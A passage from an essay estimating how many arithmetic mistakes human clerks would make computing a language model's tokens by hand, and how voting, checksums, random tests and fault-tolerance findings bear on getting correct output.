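Training would reduce mistakes only to a limited extent. For step-by-step work in calm conditions, Swain and Guttmann give the same error rate for experienced workers and novices with less than six months in the job. Under moderately high stress, the novices' rate is twice that of experienced workers. Panko cites several other studies in which inexperienced people made about twice as many errors as experienced ones, and argues that practice soon stops reducing errors even when people keep improving in other ways.

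Boredom could cancel out that gain. The handbook doubles its error rates under very low stress, when a job isn't demanding enough. Adding products to a running total all day is surely that kind of job, and doubling would turn 1% into 2%. But Swain and Guttmann call such adjustments highly speculative, and the inspectors in the experiment had only about 58 opportunities each, far too few to show how a clerk would perform in the third month of the job.

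Working fast also causes mistakes. Panko notes that researchers in linguistics can cause errors just by asking people to hurry. A clerk who spends five seconds on a multiply-add will probably make more mistakes than one who spends ten, so an office can't plan on both the shortest times and the lowest error rates.

People often catch their own mistakes because an answer looks wrong. *Simulation of Human Error in Reinforced Concrete Design* (Stewart, 1992) includes this in a model of the calculations for a concrete beam, in which the designer redoes a step if the result falls outside reasonable expectations. Engineers can do this because they know roughly how much steel a beam needs, but a clerk running GPT-1 wouldn't know whether the 411th number in a list should be 0.3 or −3, and so would miss many mistakes that an engineer would notice.

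### The mistakes a clerk would make

A clerk might get a product wrong, for example by remembering 7 × 8 as 54. Long multiplication of two five-digit numbers gives 25 chances to make this kind of mistake, and the carrying and adding give more chances for error. A mistake in the leading digits changes the answer by several per cent, while one in the last digits may disappear when the clerk rounds.

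A slipped decimal point is more serious. A clerk who multiplies 0.04 by 0.3 and writes 0.12 instead of 0.012 has made the product ten times too large. With four-bit weights, forgetting a scale factor could cause a similar error. If the factor for a group of 32 weights is 1/64 and the clerk leaves it out, the group's contribution to the total is 64 times too large.

People sometimes forget to include a number when they multiply. In one of Panko's spreadsheet experiments, 53% of the errors were omissions, and almost all of the omissions came from two sentences in the instructions. These sentences described crews of two working three eight-hour days, or 2 × 3 × 8 = 48 hours of labour, and participants often left out one of the three numbers.

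A wrong sign changes the total by twice the size of the product. If the running total is 5.0 and the next product is −0.8, the new total should be 4.2. A clerk who misses the minus sign gets 5.8, which is too high by 1.6.

Clerks would also lose their place. Swain and Guttmann describe how a worker following written instructions looks up to read a gauge, returns to the wrong line and skips a step. On a list of more than ten items, they estimate that people omit 1% of the items if they don't tick them off and 0.3% if they do. For each total in GPT-1's first table, a clerk has to go through 768 weights. At 0.3%, the clerk would skip about two of them, even with careful ticking. (The handbook's estimates are for lists of instructions, and people may do better or worse with columns of numbers.)

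Skipping a row in the weights but not in the activations is much worse than leaving out one product. Suppose the weights are 0.4, −0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, and the activations are 3, 2, 5 and 1. The correct total is 1.2 − 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.5 = 2.5. If the clerk skips −0.1, they multiply 0.2 by 2 and 0.5 by 5, so the total is 1.2 + 0.4 + 2.5 = 4.1. In a list of 768, skipping row 300 this way would spoil all the products after it. The clerk would have an activation left over at the end, though, which is a clue that something went wrong.

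Opening the wrong page can spoil up to 2,000 products at once, and it's an easy mistake to make if the pages look alike. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts considered a case in which an operator has to open valves 1860A and 1860B about half an hour after a major accident. The switches for these valves are right beside those for valves 1863A and 1863B, which have nearly the same labels. The analysts put the chance of choosing the wrong pair at 1 in 100, and estimated that three-quarters of those mistakes would involve the neighbouring pair. Eighty volumes containing only numbers would pose the same problem, because almost every shelf would hold similar-looking volumes side by side.

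People can also miswrite or misread the numbers they pass between desks. Swain and Guttmann warn about procedures in which a worker has crossed out a printed value and squeezed a new one between the lines. Clerks who correct their own sheets would produce many numbers like that. About 65,000 activations enter GPT-1's tables for one token, and each is used in about 1,800 multiply-adds on average. If clerks miscopy 0.1% of the activations before sharing them out, about 65 activations and more than 100,000 products will be wrong, even if everyone multiplies perfectly.

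The 1975 study also allowed for one mistake making the next more likely, as when one technician sets three amplifiers in turn. It put the chance of setting the first one wrongly at 1 in 100 and the chance of then repeating the mistake on the second at 1 in 10. After two mistakes, it treated a third as certain. All three would therefore be wrong once in 1,000 times, compared with once in a million if the mistakes were independent. Similarly, a clerk who picks up the wrong strip of products could use it all morning.

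### Expected mistakes for one token

The following table multiplies the operation counts by three error rates to estimate how many mistakes people would make. It doesn't count results that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake, such as the product a clerk gets by correctly multiplying a miscopied activation.

| Model | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | Error rate for one expected mistake |
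|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | 1.2 million | 116,000 | 1,200 | 1 in 116 million |
| A dense model with 8 billion parameters | 80 million | 8 million | 80,000 | 1 in 8 billion |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 160 million | 16 million | 160,000 | 1 in 16 billion |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 1 billion | 104 million | 1 million | 1 in 104 billion |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 4 billion | 404 million | 4 million | 1 in 404 billion |

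For clerks working alone, the 1-in-100 column is the most realistic, though the experiments that counted errors per digit suggest a somewhat higher rate for five-digit numbers. Four-bit weights would lower the rate only slightly, to perhaps 0.8%. Reading the weight and finding its product on the strip might each go wrong 0.1% of the time, and adding a three-digit product to the total with a pen would go wrong another 0.6% of the time at the students' rate. Most of the errors would come from the addition, which is still needed with four-bit weights. An adding machine wouldn't clearly help, since three keystrokes at 0.2% each also come to 0.6%.

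These rates could be wrong by a factor of ten without changing the conclusion. If clerks made one mistake in 1,000 operations instead of one in 100, they would still make over 100,000 mistakes in calculating one GPT-1 token. At the 1-in-100,000 limit, they would make about 1,200. If mistakes were independent, the chance of making none would then be less than 1 in 10^500.

Clerks would need an error rate of 1 in 116 million to average one mistake per GPT-1 token, which is over a thousand times lower than that limit. At ten seconds per multiply-add, a clerk with that error rate would average one mistake in about 160 years of work, or four forty-year careers. To average one mistake per token for Llama 3.1 405B, a clerk could make only one mistake in about 560,000 years. At these error rates, the chance of a run with no mistakes would still be only 37%. A 99% chance for GPT-1 would require an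 error rate of about 1 in 12 billion.

The mistakes would also be spread through the work, so hardly any of it would be right. Each total in GPT-1's first table is a sum of 768 products. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of getting all 768 right is 0.99^768, or about 1 in 2,250. The table produces 2,304 totals, so the clerks should expect about one to be right. Each total in the shrinking table is a sum of 3,072 products, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 26 trillion.

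If the clerks made one mistake in 1,000 operations, they would get 46% of the 768-term totals right. At one in 100,000, they would get more than 99% right, but about 18 of the 2,304 totals would still be wrong. The clerks would pass those 18 on to the attention step without knowing they were wrong.

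## How much checking would make the result correct

At an error rate of 1%, clerks would make about 1.2 million mistakes computing one GPT-1 token, and they would have to find them all to get every number right. Rereading finished work takes about as long as doing it again and misses hundreds of thousands of mistakes. Arithmetic checks in the right places could in theory remove nearly all the mistakes with about 60% more labour, as long as people don't all make the same ones.

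### Reading the work again

People are much worse at finding mistakes than at avoiding them. According to Panko's 2016 review, one person inspecting program code finds 20% to 40% of the errors. His 2008 review gives 40% to 60% for one person and 70% to 80% for groups. In nine experiments with over 1,000 participants, people found an average of 60% of the errors in spreadsheets.

Simple slips are easier to spot, but only if they look wrong. Panko reports that people proofreading a text notice 85% to 95% of misspellings such as "ther" for "there", but only about 70% of those that make another real word, such as "love" for "live". A wrong digit always makes another valid number, so a checker has to redo the multiplication to find it, which takes about as long as doing it the first time.

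A reader who found 70% of the mistakes would leave about 350,000 in the calculation of one GPT-1 token. If each new reader found 70% of what was left, twelve readers would bring the expected number below one. In practice the later readers would do worse, because the easy mistakes would be gone. Panko describes an experiment in which experienced spreadsheet developers looked for 14 errors. Three of the errors were each found by fewer than 10% of the developers, and nobody found all 14. If each reader has a 10% chance of noticing a mistake, all ten of ten readers will miss it 35% of the time.

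The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts assumed that an inspector misses one error in ten, and that someone on a general walk round the plant without a checklist misses half the valves left in the wrong position. They gave almost no credit for signatures, because people who sign for the same task every day stop thinking about it. They gave much more credit to a two-person team that adjusted some sensors, swapped roles and then tested them. Someone checking a hand calculation needs something to calculate too, and the obvious choice is to repeat the original calculation.

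### Doing the work more than once

Suppose two clerks do each multiply-add separately and compare answers. If they disagree, a third clerk does it too, and the office keeps the answer that two of them share. In the worst case, wrong answers always match each other, so the result is wrong whenever at least two of the three clerks are:

chance of a wrong result = 3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 3p²

At p = 1%, this is about 1 in 3,400. The third clerk works only when the first two disagree, which happens about 2% of the time, so the total labour is 2.02 times the original.

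To reduce errors further, the office can treat each group of three as a single, more reliable clerk and take the majority answer of three groups. This requires nine copies of the work, and a third level of voting requires 27.

| Copies | Error rate | Mistakes in one GPT-1 token | Mistakes in one token from an 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1.2 million | 80 million |
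| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 35,000 | 2.4 million |
| 9 | 1 in 3.8 million | 31 | 2,100 |
| 27 | 1 in 4.7 trillion | 0.00002 | 0.002 |

For the 8-billion-parameter model, the office needs all three levels of nesting to expect less than one mistake. Nesting is wasteful, since a single vote among 13 clerks would also be enough.

The clerks have to compare results after every multiply-add. If they compared only finished totals of 768 products, each total would have a 1 in 2,250 chance of being right, and the office would need thousands of attempts to get two correct ones.

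These figures also assume that nobody makes a mistake in counting the votes. The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with this problem in a 1956 paper on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. He considered yes-or-no signals and a part that takes the majority of three of them but gives the wrong output with probability ε. If each incoming signal is wrong with probability η, the outgoing one is wrong with probability

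ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

Repeated voting keeps the error rate low if the vote counter's own error rate, ε, is below 1/6. If ε is above 1/6, the signal decays until it is no better than a coin toss. Even when voting works, it can't reduce the error rate below ε. For example, if the vote counter is wrong once in 1,000 times, a 1% error rate in the signals falls to 0.13% after one vote and 0.10% after two, then stops falling.

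Von Neumann avoided relying on any single counter by carrying each signal on a bundle of wires, with many voting parts working side by side, and reading the bundle as "yes" if most of its wires carried a "yes". The chance of a wrong reading falls exponentially as the bundle grows, although the bundles in his examples needed thousands of wires. An office could do the same on a smaller scale by keeping several sheets for each number and having every clerk who uses the number compare them. It should also pass on the sheets that show the majority number, since copying that number onto a new sheet could introduce another mistake.

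### A million steps without a mistake

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting with language models on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. Language models that tried to solve the puzzle in one go had gone wrong after a few hundred moves at most.

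The researchers instead used several separate agents for each move. Each agent was a fresh request to GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the general procedure, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and replied with the next move and the new position. The system accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. The system solved the whole puzzle without a mistake.

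If there is only one possible wrong answer, the chance that it wins is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where p is the error rate of a single answer and k is the required lead. Short answers were wrong about once in 1,000 times, so a lead of three brings the error rate down to about one in a billion. Over a million steps, that leaves roughly a 0.1% chance of any mistake.

Nearly all the cost came from the minimum of three answers per step, about 3.1 million in total. Few steps needed many more than three. The researchers had estimated the cost with several models beforehand, and GPT-4.1-mini was thousands of dollars cheaper than the other proprietary models, including some that made fewer mistakes.

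The formula works equally well for people. At an error rate of 1%, each extra vote of lead makes the result 99 times more reliable, so the lead grows only with the logarithm of the length of the run:

| Run | Multiply-adds | Lead needed | Copies of the work | Expected mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1, one token | 116 million | 5 | 5.1 | 0.01 |
| 8-billion-parameter model, one token | 8 billion | 5 | 5.1 | 0.8 |
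| Kimi K3.1 Pro, one token | 104 billion | 6 | 6.1 | 0.1 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 500 tokens | 52 trillion | 7 | 7.1 | 0.6 |

The last run is about 450,000 times as long as the first but needs only two more votes per step. Voting this way also takes much less work than making 27 copies, because the office asks for extra answers only where clerks disagree.

Meyerson and colleagues also discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format. Answers longer than about 700 tokens were usually confused and circular, and about 10% of them were wrong. The researchers first used a program to try to repair badly formatted answers, but discarding those answers instead reduced the number of steps on which the first two votes were both wrong. An office could do the same by throwing away any sheet full of crossings-out and giving the work to somebody else.

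People would lack two advantages that the experiment had. Ordinary software counted the votes and passed the result to the next agent, so von Neumann's problem hardly arose. Each agent also started fresh, while a clerk gets tired and carries a misunderstanding from one sheet to the next.

### Checksums

A checksum can test a whole group of multiplications with one extra multiplication, whereas voting repeats every multiplication several times. The checksum works because multiplying several numbers by 7 and adding the products gives the same result as adding the numbers and multiplying the total by 7.

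Suppose the activation is 7 and the weights are 12, −5, 8 and 3. The printed volume gives the total of the weights, 18, beside them.

1. The clerk multiplies each weight by 7 and gets 84, −35, 56 and 21.
2. Adding these takes three additions and gives 126.
3. The clerk multiplies the printed total by the activation: 7 × 18 = 126. The two results agree.

If the clerk had written 65 instead of 56, the products would have added up to 135, and the clerk would have known this group contained an error.

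Larger groups need fewer checks but fail more often. If a group has r products, the check adds one multiplication for every r, so each attempt costs 1 + 1/r per product. The chance that all r products are right is about e^(−pr), so the clerk needs e^(pr) attempts on average. Together:

cost per product = (1 + 1/r) × e^(pr)

When p is small, this is close to 1 + 1/r + pr. Checking adds 1/r, which falls as the group grows, and repeating failed groups adds pr, which rises. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at r = 1/√p, where the extra labour is about 2√p. At an error rate of 1%, the best group size is ten products, which adds about 20% to the labour.

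| Products per check | Cost per product, 1% error rate | Cost per product, 0.1% error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 1.22 | 1.11 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.08 |
| 32 | 1.42 | 1.06 |
| 100 | 2.75 | 1.12 |
| 768 | 2,170 | 2.16 |

The weights.press volumes have 16 weights to a line, so a column of line totals would be nearly ideal. It would make the volumes about 6% longer.

The formula leaves out the additions. The ten products in a group belong to different running totals, so adding them together is extra work that running the model doesn't require. The check also covers only the products, so a clerk could still make a mistake when adding them to the running totals.

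It is better to check the running totals themselves, which tests the multiplications and the additions together. The clerk keeps one more running total, the check total, which should equal the sum of the others. In the example, the four running totals are 84, −35, 56 and 21 after the first activation, and the check total is 126. Suppose the next activation is 2 and its weights are 4, 6, −1 and 5, with a printed total of 14. The running totals become 92, −23, 54 and 31, which add up to 154. The check total becomes 126 + 2 × 14 = 154, so the two match.

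A clerk using a pen and five-digit numbers takes 870 seconds to do ten multiply-adds. The check adds another multiply-add (87 seconds) and nine additions (63 seconds), for a total of 1,020 seconds. If clerks get 1% of multiply-adds and 0.5% of simple additions wrong, they will have to repeat about one group in seven, which raises the average to about 1,190 seconds. So checking adds about 37% to the time instead of 20%.

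Checksums save much less with four-bit weights. The clerk can look up the ordinary products on a strip, but the total of ten weights has too many possible values for the strip, so the clerk has to multiply it out. At about 10 seconds per look-up and addition, ten products take 100 seconds. The check takes another 100 seconds, including 63 for the additions. With repeats, the labour is about 2.3 times that of the unchecked calculation, slightly more than having two clerks do everything.

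### Casting out nines, and checks on whole tables

For centuries, clerks checked single multiplications with a simpler method called casting out nines. The clerk replaces each number with its remainder after division by nine, which is easy to find by adding up the digits. For 347 × 28 = 9,716, the digits of 347 add up to 14, and 1 + 4 = 5. The digits of 28 add up to 10, which gives 1. The answer should have a remainder of 5 × 1 = 5, and it does, because 9 + 7 + 1 + 6 = 23 and 2 + 3 = 5.

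Casting out nines would take perhaps 15 seconds for a five-digit multiplication if the volumes also printed each weight's remainder after division by nine. Most of that time would be spent adding the digits of the product. But the check misses about one in nine random mistakes, and it always misses some common ones. Swapping two digits, such as writing 65 for 56, doesn't change their sum, and neither does misplacing the decimal point. The check with printed totals catches both mistakes.

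The same idea works for whole tables. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham used it to detect faults in computers that multiply matrices. Khosla (2026) explains in *Calibrating the Checksum* that the computer adds the columns of the second matrix together, multiplies the first matrix by that sum, and checks that the answer matches the sum of the result's columns. *ReaLM* (2025) describes the full version, with both a checksum row and a checksum column. If one number is wrong, one row and one column fail the check, and the mistake is where they cross. An office reading a prompt could use this because it takes many tokens through the same table.

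For GPT-1's first table, checking the finished totals for one token would take 768 multiply-adds and 2,303 additions, compared with 1.77 million multiply-adds for the table itself. But at an error rate of 1%, this check would always fail. The office has to remove most of the mistakes by checking small groups of calculations before a large check can be useful.

A larger sum of the same kind wouldn't catch errors that checking the small groups missed. Suppose the clerk writes 94 instead of 84 and 46 instead of 56. The products still add up to 126, and the two errors will cancel in any larger sum that includes both.

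The mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds solved this in the 1970s by choosing the columns at random. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses his test to check a matrix product supplied by a language model. For each column, the checker tosses a coin to decide whether to include it in the sum. If the tosses select the first, second and fourth columns of the example, the weights add up to 10, so the products should add up to 70. They add up to 80, so the checker finds the mistake. The checker misses the mistake if the tosses select both faulty columns or neither.

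A wrong result fails each test at least half the time. Once the coins for all the other columns have landed, a wrong column's coin decides whether that column is included. Including it changes the discrepancy, so at most one of the coin's two outcomes can make the discrepancy zero. A wrong result therefore passes twenty independent tests at most one time in a million. Random digits from 0 to 9 work better than coins, because two mistakes that cancel in a plain sum pass only if their columns get the same digit, which happens one time in ten.

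For a hand-run model, somebody must calculate the random totals of the weights in advance. Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Maverick* that when the input is a single list of numbers, calculating those totals takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication being checked. But the weights never change, so the printer can calculate the totals once and clerks can use them for every token.

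### What the checks miss

The worst mistakes are those that affect the work and the check in the same way. If the clerk misreads the activation 7 as 1, the products are 12, −5, 8 and 3. These add up to 18, which equals 1 × 18, so the check passes although all four products are wrong. Opening the volume at the wrong page has the same effect, because the wrong weights come with their own correct total. The office can reduce this risk by giving the check to a second clerk, with a separate copy of the activations and a separate book of totals.

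Mistakes can also cancel. If two wrong digits fall at random among five decimal places, they are equal and opposite about once in 90 times. In groups of ten, clerks would make two or more mistakes about 1% of the time. Some 1,400 of the 11.6 million groups in a GPT-1 token would therefore pass with mistakes that cancel. (Two mistakes that cancel within the same running total do no harm.)

Mistakes in the check itself usually just waste time, since they make correct work look wrong. They matter more in large checks. A clerk who does 768 multiply-adds to test a whole table will make about eight mistakes, so the test will fail even if the table is right. The checkers would have to check their own work, by voting or with small groups.

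Rounding makes correct results disagree slightly, so the checker has to allow a small difference, which hides small mistakes. Khosla measured this by changing numbers in the results of multiplying tables with 4,096 rows and columns, using a format that keeps only two to three significant digits. Khosla allowed a large enough difference that only one in a million correct multiplications would cause a false alarm.

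| Change to one number | Caught |
|---|---|
| One of the binary digits that set its overall size | 304 of 400 |
| Wrong sign | 156 of 200 |
| About 3% to 49% of its value | 10 of 200 |
| About 0.4% to 3% of its value | 0 of 200 |

Khosla also changed two or four numbers by the smallest amounts, and the check still caught none of the changes. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) tested a checksum on real faulty machines, using a number format that keeps about seven digits. According to Khosla, the checksum missed the faults on fourteen of fifteen machines.

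An office could avoid rounding by using whole numbers, and then the two sides of the check must match exactly. If clerks do round, small groups help, because a difference is easier to see among ten numbers than among 4,096.

### How companies could check a model's arithmetic

Customers who pay a company to run a language model have a similar problem, since they can't see whether the company ran the right model correctly. Researchers have developed several ways of checking, which take very different amounts of work.

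The simplest check is to run the model again. *DiFR* (2025) suggests doing this for a random sample of answers, because a systematic fault, such as using the wrong model, will show up in the sample. For a hand-run model, sampling would find a clerk who has the wrong strip of products, but it would miss most isolated slips. If one of 2,304 totals is wrong and a checker repeats 20 of them, the chance of finding the error is less than 1%.

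Checksums take much less work than repeating the whole calculation, as *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference* (2026) notes. *Not All Errors Are Equal* (2026) proposes reducing the work further by checking only selected layers, which makes sense if mistakes in the other layers do little harm.

Merbaum and colleagues split the work between the customer's own computer and a server the customer doesn't have to trust. The server multiplies by the weight tables. The customer's computer does the remaining steps, such as normalisation, and checks the server's multiplications with random totals prepared in advance. An ordinary laptop could produce 7 to 15 checked tokens per second from Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model too large for the laptop to run on its own.

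People could divide the work in the same way. Twenty random tests of GPT-1's first table would take about 1% of the labour of the multiplication, or about 5% if the checkers voted on each of their own steps. A small office could therefore check the multiplications of a much larger one, though the larger office would still have to get the numbers right for them to pass.

A cryptographic proof takes much more work. It lets somebody confirm a result without having the model's weights or trusting whoever did the calculation. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) describes a system that takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove a calculation as to do it, though one processor core can check the proof in under a minute. An office that trusts its own clerks would have no reason to produce one.

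In Solberg's system, which uses whole numbers throughout, the whole-number version of one 32-billion-parameter model chose the same next token as the ordinary version only 86.3% of the time. Whole-number versions of two other models scored nearly the same as the ordinary versions on two standard tests. An office could check its work exactly with a whole-number version, but it would have to agree from the start to use that version as the reference.

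### Mistakes that people share

If each layer of checking misses a share m of the mistakes, and the layers are independent, N × p × m^L mistakes remain after L layers. To get this below one, the office needs

L > log(N × p) / log(1/m)

If checkers miss one mistake in ten (m = 0.1), the rate that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts used for inspectors, a GPT-1 token needs seven layers of checking, and 500 tokens from Kimi K3.1 Pro need twelve.

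Growth is this slow only if the clerks' mistakes are independent. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's analysts considered an operator who has to close two valves after a test and has a 1 in 100 chance of forgetting each one. They estimated the chance of forgetting both at 1 in 1,000, the geometric mean of 1 in 100 (if the lapses always occur together) and 1 in 10,000 (if they are independent). If two clerks' mistakes were linked to the same degree, both would be wrong on 116,000 steps of a GPT-1 token, instead of 11,600 if their mistakes were independent.

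The language-model agents also tended to get the same steps wrong. Before Meyerson and colleagues discarded suspicious answers in their full run, the first two votes were both wrong far more often than they would have been if mistakes were independent. In a trial of 10,000 steps, they found none that went wrong in both of two runs, but the trial could not have revealed a moderate link. At about one mistake in 1,000 steps, they would have expected only 0.01 such steps if mistakes were independent.

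Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. The position listed the disks on each peg, with the top disk last, and some agents read one list from the wrong end. They thought the top disk was 14 when it was 2, and moved disk 13 onto that peg. Their votes were split because they wrote the new position in two different ways. Clerks could easily misread a form like this, and astronomers made the same mistake with the position of Kappa Cephei.

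More votes can't remove a mistake that everybody makes. If one in 1,000 of the mistakes made in computing one GPT-1 token came from a shared cause, such as a badly printed digit, about 1,200 mistakes would remain after any number of votes. The office would have to check the work by a different method or from different materials, for example by having one group multiply while another adds logarithms, or by using a second edition in another typeface.

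### The total cost

This table compares the methods for one GPT-1 token computed by long multiplication with a pen. It assumes a 1% error rate and independent mistakes.

| Method | Labour compared with unchecked work | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 1 | 1.2 million |
| One reader who finds 70% | about 2 | 350,000 |
| Two clerks, and a third when they disagree | 2.02 | 35,000 |
| Checksums on groups of ten | 1.4 | about 2,800 |
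| Checksums, then larger random checks | about 1.6 | fewer than 1 |
| Voting until one answer leads by five | 5.1 | 0.01 |

The larger random checks would each cover about 100 running totals and use random digits instead of coin tosses. About four layers of these checks would be enough to catch the 1,400 groups that pass by accident. They would add perhaps 15% to the labour, including the time spent redoing checks that were themselves done wrong.

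Under optimistic assumptions (a 1% error rate, exact arithmetic, correctly printed totals and no shared mistakes), checking multiplies the labour by about 1.6. With four-bit weights, the factor would be about 2.5, because the additions take up more of the time.

A cautious office would assume a 2.5% error rate, which the experiments with students suggest for five-digit numbers, and would have clerks vote on every multiply-add. It would accept an answer once it led by six votes, which would take 6.3 copies of the work on average. Comparing the answers would add about 6%. To guard against shared mistakes, a second office would repeat everything from a separate edition and by a different method, doubling the total to about 13 times the work of a single unchecked calculation. Adding one supervisor or messenger for every five clerks would bring it to about 16 times.

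Computing one GPT-1 token by hand without checking would take about 1,400 work-years at this speed. Checking would raise that to about 2,200 work-years under the hopeful assumptions and about 22,000 under the cautious ones.

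## Which mistakes would change the model's output

The clerks need all that checking only if every number has to be right. To get the right next token, they only need its score to stay above the others, and most of the 1.2 million mistakes we expect them to make while computing one GPT-1 token are probably too small to change that. Engineers have measured how much error language models tolerate by flipping bits in the models' numbers or adding noise to their weights. They were studying faulty chips, so everything below about clerks is inferred from those tests.

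### A last-digit slip and a slipped decimal point

Suppose the 768 products in one total from GPT-1's first table are each about 0.1 in size, with random signs. They mostly cancel, so the total is typically about √768 × 0.1 = 2.8. If they were all positive, it would be 76.8. Now suppose the correct total is exactly 2.8, and the clerk makes one mistake, in a product that should be 0.1000.

| Mistake | What the clerk writes | Change in the total | As a share of 2.8 |
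|---|---|---|---|
| Last digit wrong | 0.1001 | 0.0001 | 0.004% |
| Decimal point one place too far left | 0.0100 | 0.09 | 3% |
| Product left out | nothing | 0.1 | 4% |
| Wrong sign | −0.1000 | 0.2 | 7% |
| Decimal point one place too far right | 1.000 | 0.9 | 32% |
| Decimal point two places too far right | 10.00 | 9.9 | 354% |

Moving the decimal point one place to the right causes an error 9,000 times as large as getting the last digit wrong. Moving it to the left has little effect, because the error can't be larger than the correct product. Mistakes in addition can also be large. A clerk who forgets to carry into the units column makes the running total wrong by 1.

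Small errors cancel in the same way as the products do. If the last digit of all 768 products were off by one, equally often too high and too low, the total would typically be off by √768 × 0.0001 = 0.003, or 0.1%. If every product were too high, the total would be off by 0.077, almost 3%. Clerks should round to the nearest digit, not always up.

### How one large number spreads

When a list is normalised, one wrong number can change every result. The list 2, 4, 4, 6 normalises to −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41. If a clerk writes 60 instead of 6, the result is −0.63, −0.55, −0.55, 1.73. The normalised values for 2 and 4 are now almost the same, because the 60 has raised both the mean and the spread.

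The effect is smaller in a longer list. Among 768 numbers, one ten times the usual size shrinks the others by about 6%, but one a hundred times the usual size shrinks them by 73%.

*ReaLM* reports tests in which researchers changed the results of multiplications in two models, OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-2-7B. The models were most sensitive to errors in the attention output table and the shrinking table, which both come just before a normalisation. They tolerated many small errors there but not even a few large ones. In other tables they tolerated a few large errors or many small ones, and a moderate number of medium-sized errors did the most harm. Wrong attention scores did limited damage, because softmax turns every score into a share between 0 and 1.

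Hardware faults can produce much larger errors than a misplaced decimal point. Computers store a number in a form of scientific notation, with some bits for its digits and others for its exponent. In a common sixteen-bit format, flipping the top exponent bit turns 0.5 into 32,768. The experiments in *Not All Errors Are Equal* flipped one bit per run in three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. Across thirteen tests, average accuracy fell by at most about five percentage points.

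The damage depended heavily on which bit flipped. The model Phi-3.5-mini normally got 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions right. With the top exponent bit flipped, it got 63% right, but with any other bit flipped it still got at least 80%. Flipping one of the other exponent bits changes a number by a factor of 2, 4, 16 or 256. Misplacing a decimal point by one or two places changes it by a factor of 10 or 100, so a single slip like that would probably do little damage.

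A hand calculation would contain far more than one mistake. In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested six models with one to eight flipped bits per run, and abnormal results became more common as the number of flips rose. One of the six was the small version of GPT-2, which is a close match for GPT-1, with twelve blocks and lists of 768 numbers.

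In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped many more bits, at rates from one in a trillion to one in 10,000. At low rates, the spoiled answers were fluent but illogical. At higher rates, some switched languages or broke off early, and at the highest rates the spoiled answers were gibberish. On programming problems the change was abrupt. Most spoiled answers had faulty logic at rates up to one in a billion, and all of them were gibberish above that.

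If one bit in a billion were flipped in a model with 7 billion sixteen-bit weights, about 110 bits would be wrong. About seven of those would be top exponent bits, so a few wrongly enormous weights may be enough to ruin a model.

### Small errors in every weight

Models can tolerate billions of errors if each one is small. *Beyond Autoregression* (Feng, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested models on analogue chips, which save energy by multiplying numbers inside the memory that holds them, but get every weight slightly wrong. Sixteen chips did the multiplications for attention and the feed-forward steps, and digital hardware did the rest. Each weight was typically off by 15%, so a weight of 0.100 might act like 0.085 or 0.115.

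| Model | What the researchers measured | No noise | 15% noise | Noise that makes the result 2% worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 million parameters | prediction error | 3.412 | 3.451 | 19% |
| 125 million parameters | prediction error | 3.183 | 3.207 | 28% |
| Llama-3-8B | school maths problems solved | 74.8% | 51.2% | 3% |
| LLaDA-8B | school maths problems solved | 70.2% | 62.8% | 9% |

The prediction error of the 125-million-parameter model, which is about the size of GPT-1, rose by less than 1%. Llama-3-8B lost almost a third of its correct answers. Solving a maths problem takes a long series of good tokens, while prediction error is an average over single tokens, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that larger models are more fragile.

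There is little evidence for the largest models. Earlier studies of large models on analogue chips used models with only one to three billion parameters, according to *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026).

Rounding causes much smaller errors than these chips do. Rounding to three significant digits changes a number by at most 0.5%. In a test in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, rounding numbers to eight bits in Phi-3.5-mini's shrinking tables lowered accuracy from 85.2% to 84.4% on one set of questions and from 84.0% to 82.9% on another. Clerks could probably carry three digits instead of five without making the text noticeably worse, which would save them a lot of multiplying.

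### Weights that matter more than others

In 2024, Yu and colleagues reported that some models depend on a few individual weights, which they named super weights. Setting one of these to zero could stop a model from producing sensible text. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirmed that such weights are critical in two OLMo models, with one and seven billion parameters, but found that the effect isn't universal. Setting the largest weights to zero in two models did nothing, so the researchers couldn't identify super weights by size alone and had to look for the unusually large activations that go with them.

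If a model has one super weight and clerks get 1% of multiply-adds wrong, they will make a mistake with that weight about once every 100 tokens, including prompt tokens. Somebody could find the super weights on a computer before printing the volumes and mark them, so that several clerks do each of those few multiplications.

In a mixture-of-experts model, the router needs the same care. *Not All Errors Are Equal* warns that a single error there can send a token to the wrong experts and badly damage the answer. The router holds less than 0.1% of the parameters, so repeating its calculations several times would add almost no work.

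Both studies found that the shrinking table is especially sensitive to errors, but they differ on which blocks are. *ReaLM* reports more damage from errors in early blocks, while *Not All Errors Are Equal* reports more from errors in the last three or four. This may be because *ReaLM* put many errors into a block at once and *Not All Errors Are Equal* put in only one. An office would therefore be safer deciding what to check by table than by block.

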